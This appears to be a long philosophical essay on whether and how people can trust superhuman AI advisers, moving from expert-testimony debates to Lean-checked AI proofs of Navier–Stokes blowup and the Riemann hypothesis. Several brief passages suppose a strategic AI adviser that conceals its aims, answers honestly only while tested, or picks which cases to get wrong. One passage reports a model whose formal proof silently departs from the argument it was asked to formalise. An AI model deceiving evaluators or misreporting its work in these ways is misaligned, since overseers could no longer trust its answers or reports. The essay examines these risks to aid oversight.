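People could ask several machines, but developers often train their systems on similar data by similar methods, so the machines may make the same mistakes. Take two advisers that are each right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, where both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is 361 times as likely to be right as wrong. If one is a copy of the other, it is 19 times as likely, the same as for one adviser alone. If both are wrong on 3% of all questions, it is 31 times as likely, so the second adviser adds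 little.

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, says that dependent opinions can have some value as extra evidence and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers who chose their leader carefully give a novice some information about him, but copies of a program don't provide this kind of information because they made no such choice.

Credentials also rest on the opinions of experts. A medical school certifies a doctor once its teachers are satisfied that she has learned their methods and the basic facts of the field. Nobody could certify a superhuman adviser this way, since the examiners would have to know the answers. Auditors could certify that somebody tested the adviser properly, but that would only guarantee its track record.

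A novice can more easily find out about an adviser's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can find out who paid for a report without knowing any pharmacology. She can also find out who built a superhuman adviser and how they make money. If the adviser has aims of its own, those will be much harder to discover, and a strategic adviser would have a motive to conceal them.

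Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but she needs a way to score answers to questions that only experts can answer. He replies that a question may be too hard for her now and easy later. Most people today could only guess whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will know. If an adviser keeps getting such questions right in advance, it must have some special ability, whatever its reasons are.

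An adviser's track record is the evidence that holds up best when people cannot understand the adviser, because they can score its predictions without knowing how it made them. But a track record exists only where people eventually find out the answer. A reform may take decades to score, by which time the adviser that recommended it will be obsolete, and nobody could score a list of the animals that feel pain. A good record on old questions can also mislead people about how reliable the adviser is on new ones.

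Some philosophers doubt that novices can solve even the original problem. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have no hope of judging the disputed issue themselves, but questions whether judging the experts instead would reliably give them better justified beliefs. People who consult a superhuman adviser have an easier task in one respect. They can benefit without picking the best of several advisers, as long as they can establish that the one they consult does better than they would alone.

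### Whether to set one's own reasons aside

Suppose a doctor has good evidence that a diagnostic system is more accurate than she is. She examines a patient, forms an opinion, and then finds that the system disagrees. She could weigh its answer together with her own reasons, or disregard her reasons.

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that the fact that an authority believes something should replace a person's other reasons for or against believing it, not merely add to them. She adapts this view, called preemption, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Raz holds, roughly, that a government has authority over people if they do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. They get that benefit only if they don't reopen the question each time. Zagzebski allows objects as well as people to be epistemic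 authorities, so a machine could be one.

The main argument for preemption is that if the authority has a better track record than the doctor, she can match its accuracy by adopting its verdict every time. When she follows her own verdict instead, she is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the corresponding view of machines AI preemptionism. He rejects it but admits its appeal, since some systems are very accurate in narrow fields and, unlike doctors, don't get tired.

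Even philosophers who accept preemption disagree about its basis. Arnon Keren accepts it in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) but thinks Zagzebski overlooks important differences between political and epistemic authority. One difference is that a government gives people a new reason to drive on the left by telling them to, whereas a forecaster doesn't make rain more likely by predicting it.

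Christoph Jäger objects in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that preemption gives bad results when a person already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. For example, a student might prove a theorem and then hear her professor assert it. Under preemption, she should believe it because the professor does and stop relying on her proof. She would give up her understanding of the theorem and gain nothing. Katherine Dormandy likewise objects to a view that leaves the authority's word as a belief's only support.

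Jennifer Lackey worries more about bad authorities. Someone who grew up in a cult may sincerely regard its leader as an authority. If she replaces her own reasons with his word, she discards the reasons that could have shown her that he is a fraud. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey argues that people should neither always replace their own reasons with the authority's nor always add the two together.

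Defenders of preemption let people dismiss an authority whose advice seems absurd. If a doctor who has always been sensible tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, she should stop treating him as an authority. This safeguard is weaker against a superhuman adviser, because its advice, like some chess engine moves, may look absurd only because it is better than anything people would have thought of.

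Lange thinks all these objections become more serious when the authority is a machine. Its success may lead users to assume that its output already accounts for whatever they know. People can catch a human expert in a contradiction or see her hesitate, but many machines give no such signs of trouble. And a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained output has no other reasoning to replace it. Some of this depends on the system, since language models will hedge and offer reasons if users ask them to, though the hedging and the reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

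The main rival to preemption is the total-evidence view, on which people should weigh an authority's verdict together with their own reasons. This view does not specify how much weight their own reasons should get. If the adviser is very accurate, that weight may be so small that both views lead to the same choice.

### How much a dissenting opinion is worth

Suppose the diagnostic system is right 95% of the time and the doctor 70%. Before either of them gives an opinion, the patient is equally likely to have the disease or not. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the doctor is no more likely to be wrong when the system is. In 1,000 such cases, the results would on average be:

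| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 665 | 285 |
| System wrong | 35 | 15 |

The doctor and the system disagree in 320 of the 1,000 cases, and the system is right in 285 of those, or about 89%. In the 680 cases where they agree, they are right in 665, or about 98%. So when the doctor disagrees, her confidence in the system's answer should fall from 95% to about 89%, but she should still follow it. If she overrode the system in a random half of their disagreements, she would be right in 825 cases instead of 950. The track-record argument is an argument against this kind of partial overriding, and the total-evidence view doesn't support it either.

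The two views can still lead to different decisions when a mistake would do serious harm. A doctor who follows preemption is 95% confident in every answer the system gives. That is correct on average, but too low when her own diagnosis agrees with the system's and too high when it doesn't. Suppose a treatment is so dangerous that a doctor should give it only if she is at least 92% sure of the diagnosis. The doctor who follows preemption treats every patient whom the system diagnoses with the disease, while a doctor who weighs all the evidence orders another test before treating if she disagrees with the system.

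Several dissenting doctors can outweigh the system. The odds that the system is right are 19 to 1, and the odds for each doctor are 7 to 3. If three independent doctors disagree with the system, their combined odds are about 12.7 to 1, so the system is still right with a probability of about 60%. If four disagree, their combined odds are about 29.6 to 1, and the doctors are right with a probability of about 61%. If other doctors side with the system, the dissenters must outnumber them by at least four. If the system were right 99.9% of the time, the margin would have to be at least nine.

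Independence matters more here than the exact percentages. Four doctors who learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook count for little more than one. The doctor's errors may also depend on the system's. If the system has already used everything she noticed, and used it better, she may be just as likely to dissent when it is right as when it is wrong. By the reasoning Goldman applied to the guru's followers, her dissent is then no evidence, and she should remain 95% confident in the system's answer. Preemption is therefore the correct policy when people know nothing relevant that the adviser has missed, and the total-evidence view gives the same result in that case.

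The example also assumes that the doctor knows how accurate the system is. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it is only guessing on patients like this one. Its expected accuracy falls to 90.5%, and three dissenting doctors are enough to outweigh its advice. Doubts about whether a track record applies can matter as much as further opinions about the patient. If the adviser is strategic, an average accuracy of 95% is even less informative, because the adviser may have chosen which 5% of cases to get wrong.

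### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

People rarely have such exact figures, so they need a rule that works without them. Lange proposes that a user should defer to a machine of proven reliability unless one of four conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
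3. A human or machine authority of comparable reliability disagrees with it.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He presents this as a total-evidence view, but a user who follows it either defers or withholds judgment, and never assigns a weight to her own opinion. In practice it is close to preemption with exceptions. This is not a serious fault, because a weaker opinion should rarely change the choice. It is harder to say whether someone who cannot follow the adviser's reasoning can tell when the exceptions apply.

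She can sometimes tell that a question is outside the validated field. If researchers tested an imaging system only on adults and the patient is a child, she can see the problem without understanding the system. But the limits of a system's competence may depend on features of the image that people have no words for. The ship's surgeon with his boiled-down juice had the same difficulty, because he had no concept of a vitamin. For a reform of a whole society there may be no validated field, and then people who followed Lange's rule would never defer to advice on such a reform.

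People can detect recurring errors only if they eventually learn the right answers. A system that is often wrong about which animals feel pain would have no record of errors. Under Lange's rule, people defer when no condition holds, so the condition about recurring errors protects them least where they have the fewest ways to check, unless they also require proof that the system is reliable in that field, as Lange does before counting a machine as an authority.

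Disagreement with a comparable authority is easier to notice, because anyone can see when two systems give different answers. But if no human is comparable in the adviser's field, the second authority must be another machine, and a close copy of the adviser will hardly ever disagree with it. A user who hears no objection should therefore find out how the machines differ before she is reassured by their agreement.

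Whether the fourth condition applies depends on what the user knows. A nurse who saw a patient fall during the night knows something that is missing from the records. Lange suggests that such a user can give the adviser the new information and ask again, or weigh it herself. But a legislator who thinks that a reform will anger farmers can't tell whether the adviser overlooked this or worked out that the anger would pass. If she can't follow its explanation, asking won't tell her which. She might change the assumption about farmers and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, she learns that the adviser uses the information, but not whether it uses it well.

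Lange hopes that his rule will keep professionals skilled, because they must stay alert for exceptions. He also thinks it gives a reason for human control that doesn't depend on ethics or politics, which is that somebody has to notice when the adviser goes wrong. Both ideas assume that people will still be able to notice, and users often rely on machines more than they should. Lange expects few current systems to meet his standard. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close, when they have been through rigorous clinical trials and doctors have a way to question odd results.

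### What is missing without a human expert

A patient who can't check her surgeon's reasons knows that other surgeons can. They have similar training and roughly similar minds, so they can often reconstruct why he made a decision even if he explains it badly. Hardwig notes that bias and bad faith matter less to colleagues, who can test each other's arguments, than to a layperson, who has to accept them. The patient benefits from this scrutiny without understanding any of it. If no human understands the adviser, she loses this protection unless other machines can provide it.

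Institutions also have long experience of human error. Historians don't simply accept eyewitness memories, because they know how memory fails. Machines, however, can fail in ways that no one expects. Inkeri Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a small round patch of psychedelic colours that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. When the patch appeared in a picture, the classifiers reported a toaster, almost regardless of what else was there. Researchers can work on a weakness like this once they know about it, but no one would have predicted it from their ordinary sense of when an expert is likely to be wrong.

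Koskinen's main concern is accountability. Following the philosopher Annette Baier, she distinguishes trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance, which can only be disappointed. A climber relies on a rope but trusts the people who made it. Many philosophers of science hold that research depends on trust in this moral sense, since scientists cannot recheck everything their colleagues do. Scientists also have to trust their colleagues' value judgements, such as how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer real cases. Peer review, training and careful records help keep this trust from being blind, though each also requires some trust in the people involved.

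When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust the people who designed it and do understand it. Koskinen argues that they cannot do this with systems that are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. Even the developers of these systems cannot fully grasp how they reach their results, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them. Scientists then rely blindly on something that cannot be responsible for anything. She finds no existing theory that fits both this practice and the kind of trust science depends on.

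Koskinen considers treating a scientist and her machine as one extended agent, much as some philosophers treat a notebook as part of its owner's memory. Duncan Pritchard and Orestis Palermos allow this only if the human can respond when something goes wrong. A scientist might notice when a classifier mistakes a seagull for a toaster, but she would miss subtler errors. Andy Clark does not require such monitoring, since people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that in science, a tool's developers are supposed to take care before anyone uses it unreflectively, but the developers of an opaque system never fully understand what they are handing over.

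Responsibility may not require full understanding. A court can hold a drug company liable for harm from a medicine even if nobody knows how the medicine works. Liability gives companies a reason to test their products and compensates the victims. But a company that promises to pay for mistakes hasn't shown that it can recognise them in advance, and money is poor compensation for an irreversible reform. Such accountability may justify relying on an adviser where mistakes are limited and visible, but it doesn't give people the informed responsibility that Koskinen finds missing.

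Trusting a speaker also involves judging whether she is sincere. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, Parker DuVall (2026) recounts Elizabeth Fricker's view that a listener should believe a speaker if the best explanation for why she made her claim is that she is sincere and competent. DuVall concludes that language models can be credible experts under limited conditions, but not credible ordinary testifiers, so their word alone doesn't justify a belief. These conclusions are compatible because competence and sincerity call for different evidence. Tests can show that a system is competent, but they are weaker evidence of sincerity, because a strategic adviser could answer honestly for as long as it was being tested.

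### Reliable answers and knowledge

Angjelin Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable answers are not enough for knowledge. People have what he calls reflective knowledge when they understand the basis on which a claim counts as true. When they don't understand that basis, he thinks they must at least keep checking how reliable their sources are. He also argues that language models only pass on information that people have already justified, and that users who settle for correct answers they don't understand weaken the justification of their own beliefs.

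Superhuman advice would do worse by this standard. Someone who learns a textbook fact from a language model could, in principle, find a person who knows why it is true, but that would be impossible if the adviser had discovered something no human understands.

Reliabilists such as Goldman hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain why. Durán and Formanek apply this view to opaque simulations and name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: methods for verifying and validating it, tests of whether its results are robust, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. People can examine this evidence even though the computation remains opaque.

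Koskinen agrees that this describes well how scientists justify their use of opaque systems, but objects that it leaves out responsibility and does not distinguish trust from reliance. Reliabilists could reply that they set out to explain when results are justified, not who is to blame when those results are wrong. More seriously, some of the evidence they rely on weakens as the adviser improves. Human experts can recognise an implausible result in a field they know, but if the adviser is better than all of them, its errors and its discoveries may look equally implausible.

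John Zerilli and colleagues argue that automated decisions shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than human ones, because human thinking is opaque too. Koskinen replies that science doesn't accept a person's opaque thought process as a justification. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but she has to support it with experiments that others can examine. When a machine's output is the only support for a claim, there may be nothing comparable to examine. Koskinen doesn't object to using opaque systems to suggest hypotheses that people then justify in other ways.

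Much superhuman advice could fall under that exception, including AlphaEvolve's result and any drug recommendation that a trial can test. But if people cannot try out a reform first, they have only the adviser's recommendation and what they know about the adviser's reliability.

A person who must act on such a recommendation can do so rationally without having knowledge in Hila's sense. The doctor who treats a patient based on an 89% probability doesn't need to claim to know the diagnosis. But comprehension still matters for catching the system's errors. The four independent doctors in the example could correct it because they had formed their own opinions of the patient. If doctors learn medicine from the system, or stop examining patients because it is usually right, they will increasingly repeat its errors. Four of them might then be as likely to agree with it when it is wrong as when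 it is right.

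## Mathematical proofs that no human can read

Since the 1970s, mathematicians have relied on computer results that they cannot check by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. They argued that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to show that none of these arrangements could occur in it.

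The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can follow it from beginning to end. Nobody had done this for the computer's part of the four-color proof. Tymoczko thought mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on something like a laboratory experiment, and so had changed what they meant by a proof.

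Tyler Burge defended such proofs in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He holds that people are entitled to believe what a rational source presents as true unless they have a reason for doubt, and that this entitlement can extend to a computer. A mathematician who works through a long proof on paper relies on her memory of earlier pages, but her memory isn't one of the proof's premises. Burge thinks she can rely on another mind, or on a computer, in a similar way. His argument suits a calculator better than a strategic adviser, because the possibility that an adviser is misleading people is a reason for doubt.

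Ordinary refereeing failed for the proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids in which greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced the proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of the computer's work. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof in a language a computer can check, finishing in 2014. The four-colour theorem, proved in 1976, did not have a proof checked in this way until 2005, according to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*.

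### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it mechanically. Lean, which mathematicians used in both 2026 cases below, began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software. A user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that every inference follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results.

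De Moura gives a short example in *Lean*. A whole number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. To prove that 3 is odd, a user can submit k = 1, and the kernel confirms that 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. If she submits k = 2, the formula gives 5 and the kernel rejects the proof. The check is the same whether she found k by insight, by guessing or by asking an AI system. De Moura, who created Lean, tells users that they need to trust only the small kernel, not him or his automation.

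Even a small program can have bugs, and Lean has had some. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Agreement between the versions, like agreement between Goldman's independent experts, is thus good evidence against a coding error. But all the versions implement the same logic, and a flaw in that logic could affect every one of them.

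A proof can also pass the computer's check without proving what its author claims. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of an unfinished step, and the file still compiles, with a warning. Users can also add axioms, including the statement they were supposed to prove. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore asks anyone who announces a result to show that it uses only Lean's standard axioms and that the file with the main theorem was among those the computer checked.

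Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is a faithful formalisation, one that expresses exactly what people meant by the informal statement. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), which describes a project where an AI system wrote all the Lean, leaves this check to the mathematician. A small slip in the formal statement can make a hard theorem easy to prove. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. If someone accidentally restricted the formal statement to a region where the function has no zeros, it would be true simply because no zeros could contradict it, and the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines.

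People can use Lean to verify a proof that they don't fully understand. The Fields Medal-winning mathematician Peter Scholze had small lingering doubts about a difficult proof of his own. A team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean and found that it needed only minor corrections. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it, though in this case the proof's author did understand it.

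### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in these equations always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered a million dollars each for solutions to this problem and six others, including the Riemann hypothesis.

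On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found a blowup. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. The result was a dense 166-page manuscript. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it did not explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how one idea led to another.

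However, few mathematicians thought the result was wrong. OpenAI had also released a Lean version, which compiled as expected. Gómez-Serrano said that because of this, the community seemed to agree that the proof was correct.

People cannot understand the manuscript because they lack the kind of explanation that would let them use its ideas on another problem. Its length is not the obstacle, since a mathematician who read ten pages a day would finish in 17 days. Gómez-Serrano thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. If he is right, it is opaque only in Humphreys's weaker sense, and the opacity will go away as people work on it.

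Some mathematicians also doubt that OpenAI answered the most interesting question, because its construction needs an outside force to push the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the official problem allows this, because two of the four routes to the prize involve showing that a flow can break down, and both permit a force. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". But Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls a specially designed force a far more questionable case than a fluid left to itself. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. Even though Lean can confirm that the forced fluid blows up, people still have to decide how much this result tells them about fluids.

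On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed the harder result, a blowup with no outside force, in a 79-page paper. They have not yet released a file of numerical data that readers need to check a key step, though they promise to do so. Until they do, nobody else can fully verify the paper, even though it is half as long as OpenAI's.

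### When the checked proof is not the written one

OpenAI described its Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they contain different arguments. An AI system that has to produce Lean code that compiles can succeed by proving the theorem differently from the written proof, and Lean's kernel cannot detect the difference because it has no access to that proof.

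One of their simple examples shows how this can happen. The expression p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Suppose a student tries to prove this by saying that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are at least zero. Her conclusion is true, but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, p(x) is 1 and her formula gives −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave such a proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version of the same argument. The model returned a correct proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. A student who knew only that the code had compiled would think that her own proof was right.

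One lemma in OpenAI's manuscript bounds the size of the solution to an equation. To control the solution's first m derivatives (its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on), the manuscript uses m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5. The difference comes from how each argument adds up infinitely many terms across a two-dimensional grid. The terms shrink as the inverse cube of the distance in the manuscript and as the inverse fourth power in the Lean code. Elsewhere, Bastounis and colleagues found a bound on the effects of pressure for which the code has a different formula and a substantively different argument.

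The manuscript may still be right despite these discrepancies, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is wrong. Its shortcut looks sound, because in two dimensions the third power is enough to make the sum finite, but Lean never checked that shortcut.

The discrepancies don't cast doubt on the theorem either. If the formal statement is faithful and the kernel accepts a proof of it, then the theorem is proved, whatever the manuscript contains. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Someone who only wants to know whether a forced fluid can blow up can therefore rely on the Lean code. But anyone who wants to use the manuscript's lemma in their own work will have to check it themselves or wait for referees, because Lean certified a different lemma.

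Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. They say that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which is the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can always do this. Their result still leaves people free to settle particular cases, as the three of them did for the lemma. Comparing a one-line theorem with its formal version is also much easier than comparing 166 pages of argument with thousands of lines of code, and only the one-line comparison matters for whether the theorem is true.

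### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function called zeta. When s is a number greater than 1, zeta of s is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. A standard method extends the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at every negative even number. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. If so, the count of primes up to any given number stays as close as it can to a well-known estimate. By 2021 computers had confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

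On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website. He wrote that he believed he had found a proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

The note, much of which appears in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives only a hint of the argument. Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that certain equations have few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if each of N solutions is a zero repeated m times, N is at most D/m. Detecting a repeated zero requires differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

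Alpöge's substitute was a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which partly serves the purpose of the repeated zeros in Stepanov's method. To study the primes up to X, the chain needs √X links, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge credits Claude with working out this length, and wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a footnote in which Alpöge says that he is not yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out. He took his account of them from a machine-written summary, and he warns that it "might make zero sense". So the person who released the proof could not vouch for its argument from his own understanding. A reader who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to get through the code:

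17,000,000 lines × 10 seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 47,000 hours ≈ 5,900 days of eight hours ≈ 16 years

A hundred readers splitting the lines between them could finish in two months at ten seconds a line, but a line of dense formal mathematics would probably take longer.

The length of a formal proof overstates how much there is to understand. Specialists call the ratio of its length to that of the human proof the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026), and AI systems can make this ratio very large. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean to prove a theorem that has had a readable proof since the 1990s. Alpöge admits that his own code is "full of garbage" and thinks the argument might become much simpler, so people may be able to read a later version. He first said the work was more than 250,000 pages long, and newspapers repeated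 the figure until he explained that it was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

### How the proof was certified in a day

The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, announced on 21 November that they had "full confidence" in the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their joint statement, which the organisations that develop Lean and support Mathlib endorsed.

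They began with the formal statement. Alpöge had used the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib instead of writing his own. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it in a journal sixteen months earlier, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The hypothesis is that for every complex number s, if zeta of s is zero, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one, and the exception for 1 keeps it out of the hypothesis. A number theorist can read the formal statement and the definitions behind it in an afternoon.

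The communities then had to confirm that the 17 million lines prove this statement and not one that merely looks like it. They put the statement alone in a new file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and got the same result.

Finally, they exported the bare proof and ran several checkers on it, including Lean's own kernel and others written in different programming languages. Lean source files can run programs while they compile, which a malicious author might use to interfere with the check, but an exported proof is only data. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is sound. This addresses the worry that all the kernels might share a flaw in Lean's logic.

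Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems rest on Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproved assumptions added. One of the independent kernels took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof and con-leche took about three, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors (Techno-Science, 2026).

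Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. This omits the possibility of a mistake in Mathlib's statement, which is also unlikely because experts had examined the statement before any proof existed. The remaining doubt is much smaller than the 1% that the Kepler referees could not eliminate, and probably smaller than the doubt about many long proofs that experts have read in the usual way.

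### Where the proof stood in December

The Clay Institute has been slower to accept the result. Its website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Under its rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. As of December 2026 no journal had published a complete account that people can read, so Clay could not award the prize before December 2028. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules date from before AI.

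The delay doesn't mean that Clay suspects an error. Bridson called the announcement historic. Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his statement that the journey from there to "a place of real understanding will be long and difficult". The rules assume that mathematicians come to accept a proof by understanding it. Here they were sure of the theorem within a day but may need years to understand the proof. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that he did not understand the proof yet, but that the computer is "way pickier than I am". Maynard was "super excited" by the result but slightly unsatisfied that it came from AI, since no human fully understood it.

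Hours after Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a rival proof, a 940-page manuscript that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. Specialists can read it but do not yet know whether it works. They know that Alpöge's proof works even though they cannot read it, so anyone deciding whether to build on the Riemann hypothesis should rely on Alpöge's.

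### What people can do with the theorem

Mathematicians have proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis, or a broader version of it, is true. Those that need only the versions Alpöge proved now hold without the assumption. One of them concerns a test for prime numbers that goes back to Gary Miller in the 1970s. To find out whether n is prime, a computer runs a quick check with each whole number from 2 up to 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number of 100 digits, that is about 106,000 checks. If the broader hypothesis is true, any n that isn't prime will fail at least one check. A programmer can now rely on this without having read any of Alpöge's proof.

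But she cannot tell whether the proof would work for other functions. Alpöge covers the family of Dirichlet L-functions, and he expects the method to extend further with more time. Someone who understood the argument could judge whether he is right, because she would see which steps depend on special features of that family. The certificate doesn't help with this judgment, because it covers only the theorems that the kernels checked.

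The usual remedy is to ask for an explanation, and Rubinstein has already circulated a draft that explains some of the methods. But any explanation by people or AI systems will raise the problem that Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's manuscript. It may describe a different argument from the one in the code, or a faulty one, and compiling the code won't reveal either problem. Carter's proposed systems for translating machine science into human terms would face the same difficulty. An explanation would be less certain than the theorem, and mathematicians would have to read it as critically as any other paper.

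### Why people could trust these proofs

Alpöge's claim would have looked doubtful by most of Goldman's tests. His employer, Anthropic, first sold shares to the public that same week, so it stood to gain from a sensational result. He admitted that he did not fully understand the proof, and outsiders could not examine the unreleased version of Claude that had done most of the work. But nobody had to rely on his word that the hypothesis was true, because anyone could download the code and check it. A dishonest adviser would have found it no easier than an honest one to get the kernel to accept a false proof.

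This was possible because people understood the statement. They had known for 167 years what it would mean for the Riemann hypothesis to be true, and they wrote the formal version before the machine produced its proof. If an AI system announced a theorem about objects it had defined for itself in thousands of lines of code, the kernel could check the proof just as well, but people might not be able to say what the system had proved. Lean would not remove the difficulty with unfamiliar concepts that McGinn and Humphreys describe.

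Lean's rules, which were also fixed in advance, determine whether each step of a proof is valid, though mathematicians may still disagree about whether the proof is elegant or important. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of the principles of mathematical research, requires that arguments be open to independent verification, however long they are. Alpöge's proof meets that requirement. The declaration adds that in principle nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument. It is too early to say whether people will understand this one without the help of a company's AI.

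Finally, the checker is far simpler than the prover. Nobody can follow how Claude found the proof, but programmers can read a kernel and understand what it does. In this case, Hardwig's chain of appeals to authority ends with people who have not gone through all the evidence but know exactly why the checker can be trusted when it accepts a proof. They can also take the informed responsibility for it that Koskinen finds missing when scientists rely on opaque systems. Computer scientists have gone further with interactive proofs, in which a weak checker queries a much stronger prover and need not read the whole proof.

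A recommended reform would meet none of these conditions. People disagree about what counts as success for a reform, and no fixed rules determine whether a prediction about millions of people follows from the evidence. People could write a formal definition of success and ask a machine to prove that the reform satisfies it in some model of society. The kernel would guarantee that the proof was correct, but people would still have to judge the definition and the model.

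## What people do with advice from stronger machines

Most advice doesn't come with a proof that a computer can check. People can still benefit from a stronger machine by learning from it, so that they judge the next case better themselves, or by following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The evidence on learning is more encouraging.

### AlphaZero's lessons for grandmasters

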